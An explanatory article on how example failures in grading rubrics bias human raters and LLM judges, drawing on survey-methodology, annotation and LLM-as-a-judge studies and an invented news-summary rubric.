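# How example failures in grading rubrics affect human and LLM graders

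## What is a grading rubric, and why does it include example failures?

A grading rubric is a set of written criteria that a grader uses to score or label a response. Teachers use rubrics for essays, oral presentations and science projects. AI researchers use them to evaluate the output of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, because much of what these programs write has no answer key. For example, two good summaries of the same article may have almost no sentences in common. The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a second language model prompted to grade the first one's output.

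Many rubrics contain example failures, which are faulty responses, or parts of them, that illustrate a type of error. Rubric writers include them because definitions of errors tend to be vague, and a concrete case helps show what counts as an error. But an example can also bias the grades. A grader who has just seen one particular mistake may look for it first, see it where it is absent, or overlook other mistakes that fall under the same definition.

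### What a rubric contains

ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article for teachers, lists three essential features of a rubric: evaluative criteria, quality definitions and a scoring strategy. The criteria are what the grader should look at, such as accuracy. The quality definitions describe good and bad work on each criterion, and the scoring strategy is the method for turning these observations into a grade. Graders give one overall grade with a holistic rubric and a separate grade for each criterion with an analytic rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, also describes atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions.

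Graders can score a response or classify its errors. Scoring places the response on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or pass and fail. In error classification, the grader says what is wrong with the response by choosing a label from a list of error types. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that supports both. One of its sample criteria rates the clarity of an explanation from "unclear" to "very clear", and another has the grader choose the primary error type from "factual error", "logical error" and "no error". Two graders can agree that a summary deserves 2 out of 5 and still disagree about what is wrong with it. An example failure illustrates a point on the scale when graders are scoring, but when they are classifying errors it illustrates one member of a category without showing how far the category extends.

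Some designs combine the two. For *ResearchRubrics*, a test of AI research assistants, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write negative criteria, each describing an error that loses points when the judge finds it. The annotators in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) first marked sentences with unsupported information, then sorted the errors by type.

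The examples come from several places. CLASS's *Rubrics & Scoring Criteria* (1997), a guide to school assessment, advises rubric writers to start from the widest possible range of work samples. Chen and colleagues describe "error-inductive" rurics, which developers derive from a model's past failures. A rubric can also include passing examples, preferably ones that look as if they might have the error but don't. The number of examples varies a lot. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used essay rubrics with 10 to 18 examples each, and others with none.

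### A rubric for summaries

Suppose an editor has to check short summaries of news articles and writes a rubric with three error labels. A summary may also receive no label.

| Error label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | The summary contains a claim that the article does not support. |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a main point of the article. |
| Wrong attribution | The summary credits a statement or action to the wrong person or organisation. |

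The editor adds an example failure for only one of the three labels, "unsupported claim". In the example, an article gives 4 May as the opening date of a bridge, but the summary gives 14 May.

Published lists of error types are longer than the editor's. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) has separate labels for a wrong circumstance, such as a time or place, and for information that is not in the article. In the editor's rubric, a wrong date is an unsupported claim. *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts the FRANK list and adds "Others" and "Not an Error".

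### How people and LLM judges use a rubric

A human rater typically reads the rubric before starting and goes back to it when in doubt. An LLM judge receives the rubric in its prompt, along with the response to grade. *RubriX* (2026) points out that the judge reprocesses the whole rubric at every judgment, so it also reprocesses any example failure in the rubric each time it grades a response.

The standard prompt in *Autorubric*, for example, contains general instructions, one criterion and the response. The judge must answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and give a short explanation. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the response makes the error; a response that mentions the mistake only to warn against it does not meet the criterion. If the user supplies labelled examples, the software adds them to the prompt.

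LLM judges can be sensitive to how a rubric is phrased. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares several grading methods on one rubric in its original form, with its criteria in reverse order, and paraphrased. Results tended to shift more for methods that relied directly on the raw rubric text, though the meaning had not changed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the response unchanged, so the verdict should have flipped. It flipped in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for another. Their judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, so current judges probably make this error less often. Neither experiment varied the examples in a rubric.

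### What an example adds to a definition

Advice on rubrics warns against vague language. The instructions for rubric writers in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rule out words like "good" and "high-quality", and CLASS recommends describing what quality, or its absence, looks like. "Unsupported" is not much clearer than "good", because a grader may not know whether it covers a rounded figure or a conclusion that any reader of the article would draw. An example can settle some of these questions. McGill University's *Use exemplars to clarify assessment expectations* says that annotated samples give the criteria more meaning for students and can highlight shortfalls.

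Two studies of LLM judges offer some support for this. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without short examples in brackets, such as a study or policy that a good answer might name. The examples raised agreement between the judges' met-or-unmet verdicts and the experts' by 1.2 to 2.8 points on a 100-point measure. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples when it marked chemistry answers, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of the verdicts that changed, 54 went from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

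Huynh and colleagues got a more mixed result when they added three example essays and some context to a rubric. For word choice on one essay task, the rank agreement between GPT-4o and human raters (1 means an identical order) rose from 0.452 to 0.554. For Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Because they added the examples and the context together, the effect of the examples alone is unknown. These three experiments are related to the question of example failures but don't test it, because none of them varied only the failures.

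An example also gives graders information its author did not intend. The bridge example is about a date, so a grader may check dates before anything else. An example's topic seems to matter to LLM judges. Examples helped GPT-4o when they answered the same writing task as the essay under evaluation. They did not help consistently in a second test, on instruction-following, where the examples did not match the questions GPT-4o had to score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain the result.

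The wording of a criterion may also influence the grader. Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers on the text of rubric criteria, without the responses being graded, and the classifiers predicted an LLM judge's verdicts better than chance. This is an association, and it may partly reflect that some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it is still a reason to be careful about what goes into the text.

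Graders may also disagree about how severe an error must be to deserve the label. If the example is a date that is ten days off, a modest error, one grader may take it to mean that every small inaccuracy deserves the label, while another may treat it as the least severe error that does.

Finally, an example can hint that the error is common. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) told its crowdworkers outright that "most of the claims will be at least mildly incorrect." A lone example failure is a weaker hint. Rao and Callison-Burch balance the verdicts among their examples so that the judge does not infer from them how often a criterion is met.

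The editor's rubric shows how this could play out. The article to be summarised reads:

> On 12 March, Harwick town council voted to close the Mill Road library. Finance officer Tom Okafor said repairs would cost £2 million. Councillor Dana Reyes, who voted against, said 400 people used the library every week. It will close on 30 June.

Summary A:

> Harwick council voted in March to close the Mill Road library this summer. Tom Okafor said repairs would cost £2 million. Dana Reyes, who voted against, said 400 people used the library every week.

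Summary B:

> On 12 March, Harwick council voted to close the Mill Road library after a fall in visitor numbers. It will close on 30 June. Tom Okafor said repairs would cost £2 million. Dana Reyes, who voted against, said 400 people used the library every week.

Summary A has no error, though its dates are less precise than the article's. A grader with the bridge example in mind may still label it as containing an unsupported claim, because "March" differs from "12 March" and "this summer" from "30 June". Summary B does contain an unsupported claim, since the article mentions no fall in visitor numbers. But a grader who treats the example as the definition may check only the dates, find them correct, and miss the unsupported claim. A grader with only the definition would have less reason to make either mistake.

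### Three ways the grades can go wrong

Anchoring occurs when a grader's judgement shifts towards a value or case that the grader saw beforehand. Suppose the editor also asks for an accuracy score from 1 to 5 and shows the bridge summary with a score of 2. A grader who would otherwise give a 4 to a summary with a trivial slip may give it a 3. Some designers use anchoring on purpose. The judge prompt in *Taming Variability* (2025) includes a low, a middle and a high example to show how to use a scale from 0 to 100, because the scores would otherwise bunch together.

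Over-detection means assigning an error label more often than the correct labels warrant. For example, a grader over-detects if it flags 18 summaries in a batch of 100 for unsupported claims when only 10 contain one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When human experts found that a response violated a rubric item, the LLM judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but the judges were stricter than the experts overall. The paper attributes this to different readings of partly fulfilled criteria, and there is no evidence that example failures contributed.

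Multiple-label assignment means attaching two or more error labels to one response. This is often right, since a summary can have an invented cause in one sentence and a missing main point in another. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) accordingly allows several error types per summary. It becomes a problem when several labels describe the same fault. Suppose a summary of the library article credits the £2 million estimate to Reyes. The fault is a wrong attribution. But the article does not support the claim that Reyes gave the estimate, so "unsupported claim" also seems to fit, and a zealous grader could add "omission" because the summary leaves out Okafor. LLMs do confuse error types in this way. *SummExecEdit* (2024) analysed 350 faulty or partly faulty explanations that LLMs had given for factual errors in summaries, and found that 15.4% focused on missing details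 instead of the factual error.

### Checking a grader against reference labels

Evaluators decide whether a label is wrong by comparing it with a reference label, which they treat as correct, usually because experts assigned it. Reference labels are still judgements; *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, for instance, counts an error type only if more than one annotator marked it. Experts who used a rubric with the bridge example may also have picked up its bias, in which case comparing labels with theirs will not reveal the bias.

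In the batch of 100 summaries, suppose that 8 of the grader's 18 flags are correct. The usual measures then come out as follows.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of responses that truly have the error | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of assigned labels that are correct | 8 of 18, or 44% |
| Recall | Share of true errors that the grader labels | 8 of 10, or 80% |
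| False-positive rate | Share of responses without the error that the grader labels as having it | 10 of 90, or 11% |
| Kappa | Agreement, corrected for the agreement expected by chance | 0.51 |

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the grader, so a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false flags.

Kappa takes a little more work. The grader and the reference labels agree on 88 of the 100 summaries: 8 that both flag and 80 that neither does. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. If the grader flagged 18% of summaries at random and the reference labels flag 10%, both would flag a summary 1.8% of the time (0.18 × 0.10) and neither would 73.8% of the time (0.82 × 0.90), which makes 75.6% in all. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

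κ = (0.88 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance is large when errors are rare, because two graders who hardly ever use a label will agree most of the time by chance. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* gives this as the main reason for its low kappas. Rao and Callison-Burch report a kappa of 0.53 for two LLM judges that agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. The editor's grader has a slightly lower kappa despite 88% agreement. This form of kappa handles one label at a time, and sets of labels need other measures.

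Graders who agree closely can still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five LLM judges disagreed most, and attached pairs of passing and failing examples to about half of them. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for larger groups, rising by 0.069. Their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. The rewriting and the examples were tested together, so the result cannot be attributed to the examples alone. Still, the rubric's editor would need reference labels to notice that the judges agreed more with each other but not with the experts.

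## How do examples change the judgements of human raters?

People tend to reproduce the examples they see in instructions. Much of the evidence comes from crowdsourcing, in which researchers pay online workers to do small tasks. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well language models understand text. Crowdworkers had written the data after reading instructions that contained 8.4 examples on average.

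Parmar and colleagues read through each dataset's examples for recurring phrases of two or more words. They merged phrases with similar meaning or wording, so that "how long did" and "how long was" counted as one pattern, and kept the most frequent pattern for each dataset. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples shared this pattern, and in 10 of the 14 datasets it covered more than half of them. The same patterns appeared in 60.5% of the data that the workers wrote, an overlap the researchers call instruction bias. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the workers' questions.

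Some phrases may recur because they are the natural way to ask a question, as "how long" is for durations. To check this, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 38% of the questions written without examples and 68% of those written with them. "What is the name" appeared in 8% and 32%, respectively. These numbers are rough because there were only ten participants, but they suggest that the examples caused much of the repetition and that some of it would have happened anyway.

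A randomised trial in *Democratizing AI* found a similar effect. Workers saw an example about obesity, one about personal savings, or no example, and had to propose something for a computer to predict. Those who saw either example proposed more personal and demographic topics, and fewer about politics or current events, than those who saw none.

All these people were writing, though, and a writer can save effort by copying the form of an example. A grader has to judge a response that already exists. Studies of rating and labelling are more relevant, but none of those described here varied only the example failures in a rubric.

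### Clarifying, narrowing and reminding

An example could change a grader's judgement in at least three ways. In the editor's rubric, a wrong opening date for a bridge illustrates "unsupported claim". This example could clarify the label for a grader who was unsure whether wrong dates count. It could narrow the label if the grader concludes that only dates count and stops looking for invented causes. It could also remind a grader who already knew that wrong dates count to check them.

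These explanations predict different changes in the labels:

| What the example does | Errors like the example | Other errors under the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies | Graders label more of them, mainly if they were unsure that the label applied | Little change |
| Narrows | Graders label as many or more | Graders label fewer |
| Reminds | Graders label more of them, mainly if they would have forgotten to check | Little change |

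Narrowing is the easiest to recognise, because graders start missing errors they would otherwise have caught. Clarifying and reminding have similar effects on the final labels. One way to distinguish them is to ask graders beforehand whether a wrong date counts as an unsupported claim. If those who say yes flag more wrong dates after seeing the example, the example probably reminded them.

### Examples in survey questions

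Survey researchers have tested these explanations because questionnaires often use examples to show what a question covers. In *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues (2014) asked people about the food they ate. People reported eating more when the examples were common foods than when they were rarely eaten. Unusual examples also changed the answers more than typical ones, probably because people think of the typical foods anyway.

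In a further experiment, Tourangeau and colleagues compared open questions with closed ones. People tended to leave foods out of their open answers, but less so when the question gave those foods as examples. The examples may have reminded people of foods they had forgotten, or clarified that they should include foods they were unsure about. The researchers mention both possibilities.

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from *I Say, They Say* (Aizpurua, Park and colleagues, 2021), which reports a telephone survey of 1,761 people in the United States that included a question about multitasking. People were randomly assigned to hear the examples "watching TV or watching kids", the examples "walking or talking with someone else", or no examples. According to the summary in *The Devil Is in the Details* (Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald, 2022), the examples changed which activities people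 reported but not how many. People who heard an activity as an example were more likely to report it, and those who heard no examples were more likely to report something else. This suggests that the examples did more than remind people of activities they had forgotten, since reminders alone should have raised the total.

The 2022 paper also reports a new experiment, with a rating question. The researchers asked 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia how much confidence they had in social media, and for a random half they added "like Facebook and Twitter". The examples lowered the ratings:

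| Confidence in social media | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| None at all | 23.7% | 28.7% |
| Quite a lot or a great deal | 21.0% | 14.3% |

The effect was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.102 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Most of the difference came from Slovenia, and there was none among people with a university-level education. Aizpurua and colleagues suggest that people who put less effort into a question rely more on its examples. If that is right, a hurried grader may be more influenced by examples than a careful one, but education is only a rough proxy for effort or ability.

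After the rating, respondents marked which of 15 listed platforms they had considered. Both groups picked between four and five on average, and nearly eight in ten people picked Facebook whether or not the question had mentioned it. So the examples didn't remind more people of Facebook, and mostly didn't stop them from considering other platforms. Only Snapchat and "other" were less common in the group with examples. The examples may have slightly narrowed what people considered, or the difference may be due to chance. The list may also have prompted people to pick platforms they hadn't thought about during the rating.

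The ratings changed even though people reported considering much the same things. An example may therefore change how much weight a person gives to something, even if it doesn't change what they notice. For instance, a grader who has read the bridge example could find the same faults in a summary as before but take a wrong date more seriously.

*Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* helps explain why the results differ. It describes a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers expected people to report more events when the examples were of kinds that don't easily come to mind, and possibly fewer when the examples were of kinds that do. The results were generally consistent with this. In a rubric, then, an example of an unusual failure may usefully remind graders to look for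 it, while an example of an obvious one may add little and draw attention away from other failures.

*Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions* (Tourangeau, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments designed to distinguish clarifying from narrowing. One compared several versions of an ethnicity question to see whether examples clarify which borderline answers are acceptable. The researchers also checked whether people simply reported the examples. Aizpurua and colleagues interpret this study and the food study as showing that respondents are generally more likely to choose the examples they receive, a result that on its own fits all three explanations.

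Interviews offer limited evidence of how examples narrow people's answers. The consulting firm ICF (2017) tested questions about food in six long interviews and found that people focused too closely on the examples and sometimes left out things they should have reported.

Examples may influence graders less than survey respondents, particularly when the response they are grading is short enough to check line by line. A survey respondent has to search their memory, while a grader has the text in front of them. But a grader can still forget to look for a particular failure, such as an invented cause.

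### Examples in labelling instructions

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of examples in a labelling task. In the study, 864 people marked medical instruments in 14,040 images from surgery. Of these, 156 were professional annotators at four companies and 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They worked from one of three sets of instructions: a short text, a longer text, or the longer text with example pictures. The longer text described the instruments in more detail and covered counterexamples and uncommon cases.

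The researchers compared each annotation with a high-quality reference and counted it as a severe error if the two did not overlap at all. The longer text alone made no significant difference. When pictures accompanied it, severe errors fell in all five groups of annotators, by between 13.6% and 52.3%, and the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the short text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50).

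The pictures did not significantly improve how accurately annotators marked an instrument once they had found it. The gain came mainly from difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping objects. One would expect this if the pictures clarified what counts as an instrument, but they also included rare cases, so they may have worked as reminders. If the pictures narrowed anyone's idea of an instrument, the harm was smaller than the benefit.

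Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who expected both longer descriptions and pictures to help. Only the pictures helped, so it is risky to choose a rubric by asking graders which version they find clearer.

This is good evidence that examples can help people apply a label, but it may not carry over to rubrics for text. A picture shows something that is hard to put into words, whereas an example failure in a rubric for summaries is just more text. The pictures also showed annotators what to mark in an image, while an example failure illustrates a mistake in somebody else's work. Finally, missing an instrument is a different error from flagging a sound summary, so a large drop in missed instruments is weak evidence about whether an example failure causes over-detection.

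### Anchoring on earlier labels and scores

Anchoring is easier to demonstrate when people see a proposed answer for the item they are judging. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied people who label the grammatical structure of sentences, often by correcting a program's first version to save time. The researchers found clear anchoring on the program's output. The corrected labels were worse than labels people produced from scratch, and they made the program look more accurate than it was.

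The same thing could happen when evaluators build reference labels for an LLM judge. Suppose the editor asks an expert to correct the judge's labels instead of labelling from scratch. The expert may leave a doubtful "unsupported claim" label in place, and it would then count as correct even though the expert would not have chosen it independently.

An example failure is a weaker anchor, since it comes from a different response and does not propose an answer for the one under review. Berzak and colleagues showed that seeing a label can bias trained people towards it, but we can't tell from their result how strongly an example in a rubric would bias them.

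Essay raters are deliberately given anchors. Before marking, they study anchor papers, which are sample essays that each represent a score, and they compare new essays with these samples so that all raters have the same idea of what a 2 or a 4 looks like. A full set covers the whole scale, so a rater can judge whether an essay is better than the 2 and worse than the 4. A rubric with a single example failure shows raters only the low end. That could make an average response look good by contrast, or it could draw attention to any resemblance to the failure and pull the score down. The experiments above don't settle which is more likely.

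### How rubrics affect strictness

A rubric can make graders stricter even if it contains no example failures. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) followed four undergraduates and an instructor who scored written answers to four statistics questions as 0, 1 or 2. At first, the graders had only a model solution and some spoken guidance. They then watched a training webinar, wrote rubrics in pairs and used those rubrics to grade.

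The undergraduates said that grading felt more "strict" with a written rubric because it left less room to give students the benefit of the doubt. They also found it easier to decide on a score. Average scores looked lower on two of the four questions, but the rubric may not be the only reason, because the graders scored a different random sample of students each time and received training in between.

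Agreement among all five graders also rose, on a measure similar to kappa, from 0.688 on the first day to 0.784 on the fifth, when they used a detailed, expert-developed rubric. It was still 0.778 ten weeks later. Three of the four undergraduates moved closer to the instructor during the first week. The fourth, who had the most experience, had agreed well with the instructor from the start and did not improve. Beckman and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of the better rubric from that of the training.

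In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices*, Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2018) had 15 physics teaching assistants grade two solutions to the same problem. Both reached the correct answer. The detailed solution included the reasoning but contained two mistakes that cancelled out, while the brief one was three lines with no explanation. The rubric rewarded students for showing how they had solved the problem. Four of the researchers used it to produce the expert scores.

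| Average score out of 10 | Detailed solution | Brief solution |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants, before they had the rubric | 7.93 | 7.07 |
| Assistants, with the rubric | 7.98 | 6.07 |
| Experts, with the rubric | 6.50 | 4.00 |
| Assistants, at the end of the semester, without the rubric | 8.16 | 7.65 |

The rubric lowered the average score for the brief solution by a point and left the average for the other almost unchanged. It also made the assistants' scores for the brief solution less spread out, reducing the standard deviation from 2.71 to 1.68. But the assistants remained more generous than the experts, and their stricter marking of the brief solution had disappeared by the end of the semester, when they graded without the rubric again. They had also discussed both solutions in class before using the rubric, which may have contributed to the change.

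The rubric gave one point for mathematics but described only the successful case, in which the student applied the algebra adequately. The experts withheld this point from the detailed solution because it contained mathematical errors, but the assistants largely agreed that its algebra was adequate. The same thing happened with a second detailed solution, to a similar problem.

Similarly, most assistants gave the brief solution credit for its physics principles, although it stated none. The rubric had a line for stating a useful principle and another for stating an unhelpful one, but none for stating no principle. It did have a line for a missing diagram, and the assistants agreed that the diagram was missing.

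This pattern suggests that graders look for the failures a rubric lists and are more forgiving of those it leaves out. But there are other explanations. A missing diagram is easier to spot than an algebra mistake. Some assistants also disliked taking points off a correct answer, and one said in an interview that he "didn't really follow every instruction" in the rubric. Marshman and colleagues did not compare the rubric with and without a line for faulty mathematics, so their study cannot show that the omission caused the generous marks.

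The rubric described performance but gave no example failures, so the study is only indirect evidence about examples. An example could still create a similar gap. A grader who used the bridge example as a checklist would treat an invented cause much as the assistants treated the faulty algebra.

### How criteria change during grading

Graders often work out what they want from a response by reading responses. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for the way graders revise their criteria as they see more outputs. Criteria drift is different from widening a category when its cases become rare.

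Suppose the editor begins by treating every inexact figure as an unsupported claim. After twenty summaries, most of which round their figures sensibly, the editor decides that rounding is fine. This may well be a better rule, but the first twenty summaries were labelled under the old one. Unless the editor regrades them, two identical summaries could receive different labels because one came earlier in the batch.

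The undergraduates in the statistics study described something similar. When they had only a model solution, some made a "mental rubric" and tried to keep to it, while others went back to answers they had already scored to check whether the new one was better or worse. When they later wrote their own rubrics, they revised them after meeting answers that were hard to grade. They said they relied less on comparisons once they had a written rubric.

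Beckman and colleagues also had the graders score one set of answers twice, ten weeks apart, with the same detailed rubric. The weighted kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for the instructor and ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 for the undergraduates. Weighted kappa measures agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Some of the changes in scores may come from drift in the graders' criteria, but inconsistent grading would also produce them. Drift would probably produce a pattern, such as more lenient scores for one kind of mistake.

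Reading graders' explanations can reveal distinctions that the original labels did not capture. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), five crowdworkers judged how complete each answer to a question about an article was. Each worker chose one of four labels, from "complete" to "missing all", and explained their choice. Agreement was low even on whether an answer was complete or not, with a kappa of 0.328.

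The explanations showed that some of the disagreement came from workers who saw the same fault in an answer but labeled it differently. In one case, several workers noted that an answer left out information about sherpas who might not return, but they disagreed about whether the omission was minor or major. After reading such explanations, the researchers wrote a more detailed rubric that took off 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer. Because the researchers revised the criteria rather than the workers doing so, this does not directly show drift in graders. But it shows why a rubric's author may not know which distinctions matter until people have started using it.

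The same problem affects the choice of example failures. The editor picked the bridge example before seeing the summaries, and the most common unsupported claims may turn out to be invented causes. An early example could also influence how the criteria develop. It is the first case a grader sees, and if they compare later summaries with earlier ones, it may become the standard for how serious an error has to be to count as a failure.

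## How does an example shift the scores an LLM judge gives?

An LLM judge usually grades each response in a separate call, with the rubric's example in the prompt every time. The example can therefore become its standard for a whole batch, while the first summary it grades can't affect later grades. The judge calculates a probability for each word or number that could come next, given all the text in the prompt, and the most probable one usually becomes the grade. If a summary has a 52% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 3, an example can change the score by shifting those probabilities slightly.

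Most of the experiments below varied examples that had a verdict or score attached. These are similar to the example failures that illustrate error types in a rubric, but none of the experiments varied only those failures.

### Frequent and recent labels

Researchers noticed the problem before LLM judges were common, while studying few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples followed by a new case. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label others, half of which were positive. The model favoured whichever label was more frequent in the prompt, as well as labels near the end of the prompt, and the second bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples and then one negative, the smallest version they tested called nearly 90% of the reviews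 negative. Reordering the same examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, which is near chance, to 93.4%.

Adding a single example also lowered average accuracy on a task with 14 possible topics, from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's label. A rubric with one example failure is a similar prompt, since it also shows one solved case with one label.

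They measured the bias by giving the model nothing to judge. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, and "N/A" in place of a review, GPT-3 still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty case:

adjusted score = p(label, given the review) / p(label, given "N/A")

Suppose the model scores a real review as 60% positive and 40% negative. The adjusted scores are 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05 for negative, so the verdict changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it requires the model's probabilities, which some providers don't reveal.

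Later work finds the same bias in newer models, though its strength varies. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, repeated the test with four examples and found weaker effects in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read medical images and found that they predicted a positive diagnosis more often when more of the examples had one. The increase was nearly linear.

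In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to judge whether generated answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. They kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the four graded examples in the judge's prompt. They then compared the judge's acceptance rate with a human consensus, for which another language model settled disagreements.

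| Examples marked acceptable | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 66.0% and 61.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples were acceptable answers, the judge became far too lenient, wrongly accepting 66 answers on NExT-QA and wrongly rejecting 7. When most were unacceptable, it did not become too strict, wrongly accepting 33 and wrongly rejecting 30. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to accept answers, so examples could make it more lenient more easily than they could make it stricter. They didn't record the probabilities that would confirm this. The result also rests on one set of examples for each imbalance, and the mostly acceptable set had a different mix of question types.

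The direction of the effect may depend on how the prompt words the question, so this experiment doesn't establish that example failures are harmless. "Yes" meant that the answer was acceptable, so we can't tell whether the judge leaned towards accepting or towards the word "Yes". If it leaned towards the word, example failures could make a judge flag more errors when the editor asks "Does the summary contain an unsupported claim?", because the bridge example is then a "Yes".

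The acceptance rate also depends on which example is chosen. With a single example in the prompt, it ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% on the full NExT-QA test across five random choices. Some of that spread came from differences in the answers, because the model that wrote them saw the same example as the judge.

### Examples with a score

When Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) were using an LLM judge to score a financial advice assistant, they added one example of a response worth 4 points, and the scores of other, unrelated responses shifted. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* was prompted by this observation.

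Their experiments tested a related kind of example, a reference answer with a score attached. The judges used a rubric to score responses from 1 to 5, first without a reference answer and then with one. The two datasets included reference answers that scored 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing answers that fitted the rubric's descriptions of scores 1 to 4 and checking each other's work.

Adding an answer worth 5 changed more than a third of every judge's scores. The average change in this table includes the scores that stayed the same.

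| Judge | BiGGen Bench: scores changed | BiGGen Bench: average change | FLASK: scores changed | FLASK: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.56 | 45.6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 0.49 | 45.1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 0.77 | 44.6% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 0.44 | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.4% | 0.41 | 48.6% | 0.62 |

For comparison, listing the rubric's levels from 5 down to 1 changed 23% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores on these datasets. But changes can also improve the scores. The judges' scores followed the human scores more closely with a reference worth 5 than with a lower-scoring reference or none.

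References worth 1 to 4 tended to bias DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models toward the reference's own score. A reference worth 2 resembles an example failure because it is a poor answer with a low grade. However, it answers the same question as the response under review, so a judge can compare the two point by point, while the bridge example comes from a different article. Li and colleagues changed both the answer and its score, so either the poor writing or the low number could have lowered the judges' scores.

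In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on RewardBench 2, where each question has four responses, one of which is the best. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and was counted as right only if the best response alone received the highest score. The researchers then gave the judge an example, which was an already scored response to another question from the same category, such as mathematics or safety. A "high" example was the best response to that question, and a "low" example was one that the benchmark counts as worse. Another version used an example from a different category.

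| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One high and one low | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The low example did best with one call, possibly because it is easier to tell a response apart from a known bad one. But the 95% interval around the result without an example is 2.1 points either way, so the order of the variants could be due to chance. The gains also disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores for each response. They conclude that an example mostly steadies the scores, which averaging does anyway. The example from another category did as well as the high one, which suggests that it helped by showing how to use the scale.

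They also tried the low example together with a one-sentence criterion for each category. With eight calls, GPT-5.4 reached 83.6% with the criterion alone and 82.6% with both. A smaller version of the model reached 81.5% and 79.2%. Adding the example to the criterion didn't improve either model's result, and it may have made the smaller model slightly worse.

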